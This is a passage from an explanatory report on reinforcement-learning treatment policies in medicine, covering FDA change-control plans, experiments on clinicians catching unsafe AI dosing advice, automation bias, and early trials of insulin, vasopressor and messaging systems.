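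The rules for US government-funded trials also required the Oralytics researchers to register their treatment in advance. The team registered the learning procedure and automated it as far as possible, so that other scientists could repeat the trial even though the policy changed every week. Being able to repeat the procedure doesn't guarantee that every policy it produces is good.

For a treatment such as vasopressors, scheduled updates are a sensible compromise. The hospital uses one numbered version while developers prepare the next. Before the hospital switches, clinicians read the clauses that have changed, developers test the new version on recent patients, and the hospital runs a silent trial. The hospital stores each recommendation with its version number so that an investigator can reconstruct it later. Zhao recommends monitoring treatments, outcomes, clinicians' overrides and data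 quality between updates, and reviewing the policy or returning to an earlier version if these change materially.

A hospital can also update a policy too often to evaluate each version. Suppose it treats 100 patients with septic shock a month and 20 per cent of them die. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the death rate is about plus or minus 8 percentage points after one month and 2 points after a year. With monthly updates, the hospital would replace each version long before it could tell whether that version had raised or lowered mortality.

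### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a company that sells a treatment policy as a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. In December 2022, Congress created an exception that lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission, but the device must be safe and effective without them.

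The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for a vasopressor policy |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned, and whether they will differ between sites | Once a year, adjust the blood-pressure thresholds to local patients by up to 5 mmHg |
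| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests and release procedure | Test on 500 recent patients not used in training, and reject any version that exceeds the dose limit |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | Thresholds may fit local patients better, but staff who move between hospitals may be confused |

The guidance isn't binding. It allows automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals or patients, so a plan could in principle cover a policy that learns continuously. The company would have to specify in advance the tests every version must pass. A change outside the plan, such as extending an adult policy to children, would generally need a new submission.

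Some treatment policies don't need a plan because they are not legally medical devices. US law exempts software that only advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and it meets other conditions. A short decision list is more likely to qualify than a neural network, but the hospital would then have to supervise the updates itself.

Change control plans suit software whose outputs can be checked against a right answer. A company whose program finds tumours can test each update on scans with known diagnoses. For a treatment policy, though, a test on 500 recent patients would depend on off-policy evaluation and share its weaknesses. The test could reliably catch a version that breaks a dose limit, but not one that chooses the wrong dose within that limit. For a major update, a plan could require hospitals to randomly assign patients to the old or the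 new version, if doctors consider both acceptable.

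## Do clinicians catch unsafe recommendations, and do explanations help?

Tests on past records will miss some bad recommendations, so most plans for using treatment policies rely on a clinician to catch them at the bedside. Researchers have tested whether clinicians can do this, using simulated patients and old cases. The results depend heavily on how obvious the bad advice is.

### A simulated ward round

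*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic of these experiments, run in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians saw six simulated patients with sepsis, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. The physician examined the patient, read the chart and chose doses of fluids and a vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI system's doses with four kinds of explanation, and the physician chose again. The physician then said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

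The researchers had invented all the advice. Each physician got four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for 228 trials in all. The physicians believed that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively.

| Physician's response | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
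| Either of these | 92% | Not reported |

According to the article's abstract, clinicians rejected 92 per cent of unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of safe ones. These figures are not comparable, because only the first includes requests for senior help. Including those requests would raise the second figure to at least 36 per cent. The 83 per cent figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 75 to 91, so physicians in these conditions might let through as many as a quarter of unsafe recommendations.

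Asking for help was a useful second safeguard. Physicians asked for another opinion in 40 per cent of trials before they saw any advice, and in 57 per cent after seeing unsafe advice. Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70 against 28 per cent). On a real ward, asking for help protects the patient only if a senior doctor is available and gives the right answer, and the experiment tested neither condition.

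The team also tested social pressure. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe doses to accepting them.

The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. In one case, the advice was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose in a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate. The physicians also had no time pressure and no other patients to look after.

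A policy with a sensible dose limit would make subtler mistakes. Physicians' first choices of vasopressor dose differed from the group's average by about 0.04 µg/kg/min. If our patient needs 0.10 and the policy recommends 0.13, her doctor may mistake the error for ordinary disagreement between colleagues. The 83 per cent is therefore best read as a rate for glaring errors.

### What rejecting safe advice could cost

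A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, but a usable policy would make far fewer dangerous ones. In the safety study described earlier, 2.0 per cent of the AI Clinician's choices were classed as hazardous. If a policy with that rate made 1,000 recommendations and doctors responded as they did at Imperial, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and about 284 of the 980 safe ones, so about 94 per cent of the recommendations they stopped would be safe.

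"Safe" in the experiment meant only that a dose was not dangerous. If the doctor's own dose is just as good, rejecting the advice does not harm the patient. But if the policy is better than ordinary care, its benefit comes from recommendations that differ from what doctors would have done, and doctors are probably most likely to reject those. Rejecting 29 per cent of safe advice could then lose more than 29 per cent of the benefit.

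A system that does better than doctors on average will sometimes recommend an unusual dose, and the doctor has to decide whether that dose is an improvement or a mistake. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

### Where the physicians looked

In theory, a doctor who sees a strange dose could read the explanation for it, find a flaw and reject the dose. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, looked for signs of this in the same simulation. They got usable data from eye-tracking glasses for 19 of the 38 physicians and counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

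| Average number of fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| On an explanation | 75 | 94 |

Physicians paid clearly more attention to the screen when the advice was unsafe. Their attention to the explanations also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the team calculated that the study was too small to detect a difference of that kind. It is therefore unclear whether physicians turned to the explanations when the advice was dangerous. They didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin any more than after safe advice. They may have just compared the dose with the one they already had in mind.

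Afterwards, the physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. But for each of the four kinds of explanation, a physician's rating was unrelated to how often they had looked at it.

The design also limits what the study can show about explanations. For each patient, the team used the same explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could not help a physician tell a safe dose from an unsafe one. Explanations that reflected a real policy's mistake might be more useful.

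### Do explanations change the dose?

In a 2023 experiment using real recommendations from the AI Clinician, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe on a computer for 16 patients each, with the first four as practice. The doctors saw each patient's data either alone or with one of three additions. The table shows how much each addition changed the average dose compared with the data alone.

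| Addition | Shift in fluids (mL/hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that other doctors had given similar patients | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5, and those who rated them higher did not follow the advice more closely. Doctors' general attitude to AI also didn't predict how closely they followed the advice.

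The explanation was weak. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their cluster, which helps show why the program put the patient in that group but not why the dose should work. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. A better explanation might have influenced doctors more, but that would be good only if the advice was good, and the experiment had no standard for judging the advice.

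Advice also didn't always make care more uniform. Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than their usual choice, but more varied when it was higher, presumably because some doctors followed the higher recommendation and others didn't.

### Ignoring, negotiating and trusting

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer data and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from old records. They chose moments when the AI's advice differed from what most doctors had done, and found four patterns in how the clinicians responded to it.

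| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never changed their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took parts of it, such as the fluids but not the vasopressor |
| Consider | 3 | They took all of it or none of it |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

Clinicians made the same choice as the AI about 42 per cent of the time when they saw its advice and 33 per cent of the time when they didn't. They rated the system as more useful when it explained its advice, but they didn't agree with it more often. Everyone saw the advice without explanations first, so familiarity with the system might account for the better ratings.

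The acceptance rate doesn't capture most of what the negotiators did. One accepted the idea of a vasopressor but would have tried fluids first and waited a couple of hours. Another thought the recommended 75 mL of fluid over four hours was so little that it was "like sprinkling water on her". A study that recorded only "followed" or "not followed" would count both as rejections, though the first doctor largely agreed with the plan.

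Eleven of the clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. They might raise the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help, or look at the heart with ultrasound. The AI had no access to such findings. Unrecorded information of this kind causes hidden confounding, so a doctor who overrides a policy because of it may be correcting an error that can't be detected from the records.

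### Can doctors improve on poor advice?

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) scored doctors' final decisions against an independent standard, which none of the experiments above did. It reports a randomised experiment with 228 American critical-care physicians. Five experienced specialists, who saw no AI advice, first scored every possible treatment for six difficult cases. A decision counted as optimal if the physician chose a top-scoring treatment.

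The advice came from a simple system that finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and recommends the treatment followed by the fewest deaths. Its estimated value, calculated by weighted importance sampling on 6,928 past patients, was higher than the doctors' overall. Among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, it was slightly lower than the doctors', though that difference could be due to chance. The experiment used complex cases because doctors are most likely to want help with them.

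| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who got a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those who got a list of options to avoid. Their nine-point lead over physicians who got no advice was not statistically significant. It is reassuring that they did no worse than those without advice, even though the recommendation was usually not optimal.

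Physicians who saw the recommendation chose that exact treatment 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.0 per cent for unaided physicians. This increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, which suggests some undue reliance. But when the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the vasopressor. These nearby treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones. Sivaraman and colleagues think surprising advice made physicians reconsider the case, but this explanation is tentative because only seven of the 158 who left comments said so.

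The lists did less well. When the system wrongly warned against a good treatment, physicians tended to avoid it. Some were frustrated by conflicting options with similar confidence. The set-valued policies described earlier are meant to make better use of clinicians' judgement by offering several near-equal treatments, but this experiment does not support that idea in difficult cases.

### Automation bias

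*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it. The clearest measurements come from diagnosis, where researchers know the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

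| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results differ sharply from those of the Imperial simulation. A likely reason is that a wrong mammogram category can look plausible, while an extreme drug dose usually doesn't. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

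Explanations have not reliably helped clinicians catch unsafe recommendations. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians who made diagnoses with help from a biased AI system. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them image-based explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to the harm. Nagendran and colleagues cite a similar result for treatment, where explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor advice about antidepressants.

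In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care staff in Atlanta. They found that 79 per cent agreed that overreliance on AI could harm patients. While 75 per cent would trust AI advice for a stable patient, only 44 per cent would for a critically ill one. In answer to another question, 79 per cent said that understanding an AI system's output increases their trust. These are stated attitudes, and the experiments above suggest that what doctors say about AI poorly predicts how they use its advice.

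### What can a clinician judge?

Doctors can recognise some errors without knowing the best treatment, such as a dose that breaks a known limit, a wrong reading, or a policy that lacks an important fact. It is much harder to judge whether a dose of 0.13 µg/kg/min is better than 0.10. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a related study of sepsis decisions, points out that some treatments are better than others on average, but that a clinician can't necessarily know which ones when deciding. In the 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, unaided physicians chose nearly eight different treatments for each case.

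*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used an invented disease and drug to test whether doctors can learn to judge a system's advice from experience. An AI system had labelled each patient as highly or weakly sensitive to the drug, but the labels were meaningless. Each doctor saw 60 patients, decided whether to treat each one, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

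In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, regardless of how they were labelled. Doctors treated 89 per cent of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" but only 56 per cent of the others, so many people went without a drug that worked because of a false label. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. The average doctor treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, which was enough to suggest that the drug did little. Yet on a scale from 0 (useless) to 100, doctors rated its effectiveness at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the rest.

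Trusting a label can be sensible when nothing else is known about the patient, and the task was far simpler than real medicine. But this kind of learning is harder in real medicine, because patients differ and an intensive-care doctor may never find out what happened to them after they left the unit.

### Is agreement with clinicians a sound test?

If clinicians can't say which treatment is best, developers may settle for showing that a policy behaves as clinicians do. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned "Clinician Turing Test" of this kind for a ventilator assistant. ARDS is acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The team aims to show 350 clinicians from six American hospitals nine written cases each. Each case comes with either the assistant's treatment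 plan or the one real clinicians carried out, chosen at random. If participants can't tell the two apart, the team will take this as a strong early sign that the assistant is safe and appropriate. Results were due in 2026, but the PAIR Center, the University of Pennsylvania group behind the test, lists the project as still in progress.

The test could expose an assistant that often makes bizarre choices, but it would be poor at finding rare dangerous ones. If 4 per cent of the assistant's plans were dangerous, and clinicians always recognised those as the machine's but guessed on all other plans, their accuracy would rise only from 50 to 51 per cent. The participants will also rate each plan's safety, and those ratings may be more informative than their guesses about its source.

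Agreement has a more basic problem, which the earlier example of 200 patients illustrates. Doctors gave a helpful drug to 80 of the 100 severe cases but only 20 of the 100 mild ones.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Treat severe cases only | 80% | 50 |
| Treat everyone | 50% | 45 |
| Treat nobody | 50% | 60 |

The best and worst policies agree with the doctors equally often, and a different policy agrees with them most. Low agreement is a good reason to examine a policy's disagreements one by one, but it can't show whether the policy or the doctor is right. High agreement shows only that the policy resembles current care. Ratings by independent experts, such as those the physicians gave Delphi, avoid copying the treating doctor's mistakes but still reflect what experts currently believe.

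### What the law requires of the reviewer

The US exemption for software that only advises clinicians dates from 2016. Its independent-review condition is meant to keep professionals from relying primarily on the software's recommendations. Another condition excludes software that analyses medical images or certain signals, so a policy that reads a continuous blood-pressure trace might not qualify.

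When a neural network recommends a treatment, a doctor may have only a post hoc explanation to review, and such explanations have the weaknesses described earlier. Sivaraman and colleagues noted in 2023 that recent FDA guidance treated systems such as the AI Clinician as medical devices. The FDA can revise its guidance without a change in the law, so developers need to check the current version.

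The independent-review condition requires that the software let doctors review the basis for a recommendation. A developer can meet it without showing that doctors do this or that their review catches errors. The Imperial physicians had four explanations available, and there was no clear sign that they used them more when the advice was dangerous.

The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on human oversight. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying alert to automation bias. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, explains that hospitals must appoint qualified staff to supervise each system, with the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. For AI in medical devices, these duties were originally due to begin in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed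 delaying them by up to a year.

The guide recommends "explainability dashboards" and structured override procedures to counter automation bias, but the experiments give little support for the dashboards. *From model failure to system harm* cites an argument that oversight requires a clinician to have knowledge, time to think, authority and a real chance to intervene, not just to be present.

### A workable check

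The following procedure builds on what clinicians did well in these experiments and leaves to software what they did less reliably.

1. The software checks each recommendation against fixed dose limits. It stays silent if important data are missing or implausible, or if too few similar patients received the treatment.
2. The doctor enters the dose they intend to give.
3. The software shows one recommended dose, the measurements behind it, and how many similar patients received it.
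4. The doctor asks whether those measurements are right, what else they know about the patient, and how quickly the team could notice and reverse a mistake.
5. If the two doses differ by more than an agreed margin, a second doctor reviews the case before anyone changes the drip.

Suppose our patient's doctor plans to keep her vasopressor dose unchanged, but the policy recommends raising it because her mean pressure reads 61. The doctor checks the sensor, finds it mounted too high, and corrects it. The pressure is really 68, so the doctor leaves the dose alone. The doctor could catch this error without knowing the best dose or how the policy calculates its Q-values.

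Software can catch every dose that breaks a written limit, whereas the Imperial physicians missed about one in six glaring errors. The second opinion in step 5 is also based on the Imperial experiment, and the single recommendation in step 3 is based on the 2026 experiment. Nobody has tested the five steps together.

Time is the main obstacle. Physicians in the 2026 experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case. At that rate, a doctor with 12 patients and hourly recommendations would spend about 21 minutes of every hour checking them. A hospital could reserve the full procedure for recommendations that would substantially change treatment, and review a random sample of the rest later.

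The hospital should also record the dose the doctor first chose, the recommendation and the final dose, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises for AI in medical imaging. Reviewers can then look for good decisions that the advice made worse as well as poor ones that it improved. They need to include advice that doctors accepted, because a doctor who accepts bad advice through automation bias leaves no override to investigate.

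## What has happened when such policies were tried in care?

Few policies have reached the bedside, where a clinician could check them. Zhao orders the evidence for a policy in six levels, from how researchers set up the problem to monitoring after launch.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, actions and reward make clinical sense? | Review by the people affected, with reasons for each choice |
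| Identification | Can old records support the comparison? | Checks for support, confounding and missing data |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear to do better? | Several off-policy estimates, compared with simple rules |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, sensitivity checks, worst cases |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help when staff use it? | Silent trials, randomised messages, controlled rollout |
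| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring and repeated audits |

At the fifth rung, a hospital first runs the policy silently, then shows its advice to some clinicians, and then compares patients treated with and without it. Zhao asks researchers to state the highest rung each study has reached, and wants stronger evidence for actions that are immediate or hard to reverse.

Zhao also says that higher rungs don't replace lower ones. That is a little too strict, because a good randomised trial can show that a policy works even if the policy came from confounded records. But the lower rungs protect patients in the trial from bad policies.

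### Still on the records

VentPilot, a policy for ventilator settings published in October 2026, is a typical recent example. Its developers trained it on 3,002 adults and tested it on the records of 283 others in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo.

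Nobody was treated on VentPilot's advice. Patients who are recovering well may be easier to keep on the recommended settings, so the comparison has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's comparison of doses. OVISS, the vasopressin policy, has not yet been used to guide treatment either.

### The AI Clinician in London

The AI Clinician has reached the fifth rung, at least on paper. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a silent trial in two London hospital groups. An ethics committee approved the trial in January 2022. The software reads patients' records and calculates doses, but the doctors on duty don't see the doses.

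Other intensive-care doctors review the cases instead. According to the registry entry, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, each doctor writes down a dose before and after seeing the AI's, then rates the AI's dose on a scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The team also records how often essential data are missing, how long the software takes to respond and how often it crashes. Researchers can't learn these things from old records, and a policy that needs a lactate result is of little use if the result arrives three hours late.

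A silent trial can't measure benefit, because no patient's treatment changes. The next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would show the advice on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. It would enroll 64 participants, counting both patients and doctors, to test whether the system can run in a working unit. In 2026 copies of the registry entries, the silent trial was still recruiting, with a target of 15, and the bedside study had not started enrolling. Neither entry gives results.

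After that, Imperial plans a large randomised trial. Its size depends on how much benefit the team expects. With death rates of p₁ under usual care and p₂ under the policy, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

$$n\approx 7.84\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. The AI Clinician's original scores implied a fall from about 22 deaths per 100 patients to 8. If that were right, about 100 patients in each group would be enough to show it. The registry entry gives a much more modest estimate, a relative reduction of 10 per cent. That would be a fall from 22 to 19.8 per 100, and a trial would need about 5,350 patients in each group.

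### RL-DITR: a policy that practises on a model

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, an insulin-dosing system from Shanghai. The team built it from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, covering 119,941 days of treatment. They divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime.

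The system has two parts. The *patient model* takes a patient's history and a proposed insulin dose, and predicts the next glucose level and the reward. The *policy model* chooses doses and learns by trying them on the patient model, so it can experiment without putting anyone at risk. Its training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{records}}+\varepsilon_1L_{\text{simulated}}+\varepsilon_2L_{\text{imitation}}$$

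The first term favours recorded doses that led to high rewards. The second does the same for doses that the policy tried on the patient model. The third penalises any difference from the dose the doctor gave, which keeps the policy close to ordinary practice. The numbers ε₁ and ε₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

The reward ranges from −1 to 1, and any glucose level below 3.9 mmol/L scores −1. A slightly low reading therefore gets the same penalty as a life-threatening one, and only the imitation term pushes the policy toward handling them differently.

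The patient model was also imprecise. Its glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L in the internal test and 2.28 mmol/L in the external one. The later trial's target range before meals, 5.6 to 7.8 mmol/L, is only 2.2 mmol/L wide. A policy trained on the patient model alone would often have been trained on simulated glucose levels that were in range when the real levels would not have been.

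### Blinded review and first use on the ward

Wang and colleagues then compared the system with 15 doctors on 40 past patients. A panel of three specialists, who didn't know where each plan came from, also wrote down their own doses.

| Who chose the dose | Average difference from the panel's dose |
|---|---|
| Senior doctors | 0.95 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Doctors with 4–7 years' experience | 1.27 units |
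| Doctors with 1–3 years' experience | 1.46 units |

In a second comparison, on patients from another hospital, the reviewers preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating doctor's in 64 per cent of cases. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, the figure was 66 per cent.

This is good evidence that specialists find the doses sensible. But the panel in the first comparison came from Zhongshan Hospital, which had also supplied some of the training records. The system may have learned the panel's local prescribing habits, which would make its doses look more accurate than they were.

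The hospital then connected RL-DITR to its live records, and three specialists judged 40 of its plans for 20 patients at the bedside. They initially found about 70 per cent acceptable. After working with the system for at least two more weeks, they repeated the review and adopted 77.5 per cent, well above the initial adoption rate. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. But if the second review covered the same plans, the advice had not improved, and familiarity can lead to automation bias as well as justified confidence.

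### Sixteen patients and no control group

The last step was a five-day trial in which RL-DITR recommended insulin doses for 16 patients. Doctors confirmed or rejected the recommendations twice a day and adopted 90.2 per cent of them. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24 hours. The share of time in the target range, 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, rose from 61.4 to 85.5 per cent, while the share below it barely changed (1.2 and 1.3 per cent).

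The fall was too large to be due to chance, but the trial can't show that RL-DITR caused it. The patients had poorly controlled diabetes and were in a specialist ward, where they ate standard meals and received their medicines under supervision. Their glucose would probably have fallen even if doctors had chosen every dose. The system added nothing if their glucose would have fallen to 8.6 without it, and did harm if it would have fallen further, to 8.0 for example.

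In an earlier trial, *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) treated 23 similar patients for seven days using advice from XGBoost, an ordinary prediction method. The patients' average glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L. The longer treatment may explain the larger fall, but a fall of this size doesn't require reinforcement learning.

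The safety evidence is also thin. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but with so few patients, the true risk could still be as high as 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues call for larger randomised trials.

### An adviser for meals and exercise

People with type 1 diabetes need more insulin for a high-fat meal and less for a meal before aerobic exercise, but the right adjustment varies from person to person. In *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) tested a program that learns each person's adjustment. Unlike RL-DITR, it advises people who inject their own insulin in daily life.

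According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on trials.co, a single group uses a glucose sensor and a phone app for four months. The main comparison is of glucose after these meals in the first and last months. This design suits a learning program because the first month shows how well it does before it has learned much about the person. But people may also get better at estimating what they eat or timing their injections. Randomly assigning each meal to the learned adjustment or the starting one would separate the program's improvement from the person's.

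*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial by the same group. As the title indicates, that system uses Bayesian statistics, so the trial did not directly test the reinforcement learning program. The review *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) still includes reinforcement learning for mealtime insulin among "emerging research tools".

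### iNCDSS: randomised, but not reinforcement learning

The strongest hospital trial of AI insulin dosing described here comes from the same Shanghai hospital as RL-DITR. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals to receive insulin doses either recommended by a system called iNCDSS or chosen by senior specialists. Sensors measured glucose for five days, but neither the patients nor the doctors used the readings.

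Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4 per cent of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6 per cent in the specialists' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. iNCDSS could therefore have reduced patients' time in range by up to 39 minutes a day or increased it by nearly two hours.

Ying and colleagues designed the trial to test *noninferiority*, meaning the new treatment is worse by no more than an agreed margin. They set the margin at 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. The interval stays above −6, so iNCDSS met the criterion for noninferiority. The interval also includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that iNCDSS was better than the specialists.

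The three doctors who chose the control group's doses each had more than ten years' experience, which made the comparison demanding. But they also co-wrote the study and knew which patients were theirs, so their care may not have been typical. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but with 75 patients assigned to iNCDSS, the true risk over five days could still be as high as about 4 per cent.

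Doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9 per cent), so the result is close to what the software would have achieved alone. They departed from the advice only eight times, which is too few to show much about how well they would catch a dangerous dose.

Ying and colleagues trace their algorithm to the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, not to RL-DITR, although six researchers worked on both this trial and RL-DITR. In the 2023 study, XGBoost performed best. It is a supervised method that learned to predict the insulin doses in past records, with a typical error of 1.3 units. Ying and colleagues don't describe iNCDSS as reinforcement learning. The trial is good evidence that software can match specialists at adjusting insulin over a few days, but it doesn't test a policy that learns from rewards.

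A program that predicts experienced doctors' doses can bring their standard of care to hospital wards without a specialist, but it can't learn to improve on that standard.

### REINFORCE: messages about taking medicine

REINFORCE was a randomised trial of a program that used reinforcement learning to choose text messages, not treatments. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports on the trial, in which 60 people with type 2 diabetes received electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. For six months, 29 of them also received a daily text message. The program varied five features of the messages, such as whether they mentioned loved ones or how many days the person had taken the medicine that week, and used the pill-bottle data to learn which ones worked.

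Average adherence was 74.3 per cent with the messages and 67.7 per cent without. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gain was 13.6 percentage points (interval 1.7 to 27.1). This is about twice the raw gain and only just statistically significant, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The control group received no messages, so the trial doesn't show whether learned messages work better than an ordinary daily reminder. In the Fitbit trial described earlier, learned messages had no lasting advantage over simpler ones.

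One of the team's own analyses also raises doubts about personalisation. Lauffenburger and colleagues grouped the 29 people by their responses and found that 16 responded equally well to every kind of message, so tailoring the choice of message had no benefit for them. The groups were small and the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that much of the benefit could have come from the reminders themselves.

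HeartSteps and Oralytics also randomised their messages, so phone messaging is where reinforcement learning has been tried most thoroughly on people. But messages carry so little risk that success with them is little evidence that a vasopressor policy would be safe.

### How few trials there are

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for randomised trials of software meant to influence intensive care decisions as they are made. They found ten trials up to November 2025, with about 100,000 patients in total, and only five tested AI.

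Eight trials reported improvements in some aspect of care, such as how closely staff followed a protocol or how early they noticed that a patient was getting worse. Two reported fewer deaths. One of those tested a sepsis prediction model and the other an early-warning system. Both tools identified patients who needed attention and left treatment to the staff. These results are encouraging for AI in intensive care, but an alert that leads staff to start standard treatment earlier is much safer than a policy that changes the dose.

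Diabetes has a similar shortage. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) covers seven randomised trials found in a search up to July 2026, including the iNCDSS trial. None found an increase in severe hypoglycaemia. But the systems had little in common beyond the label "AI-assisted". One was a small neural network that reproduced the doses of an existing control algorithm almost exactly, and its trial had six participants. Pooling results from such different systems can't establish whether a policy learned from rewards is safe.

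Munoz and colleagues also found that trial reports often left out where the training data came from, which version of the algorithm was used, and how clinicians interacted with it. These omissions are serious for a treatment policy. For example, a hospital that doesn't know which version was tested can't tell whether the trial's result applies to the version it plans to install.
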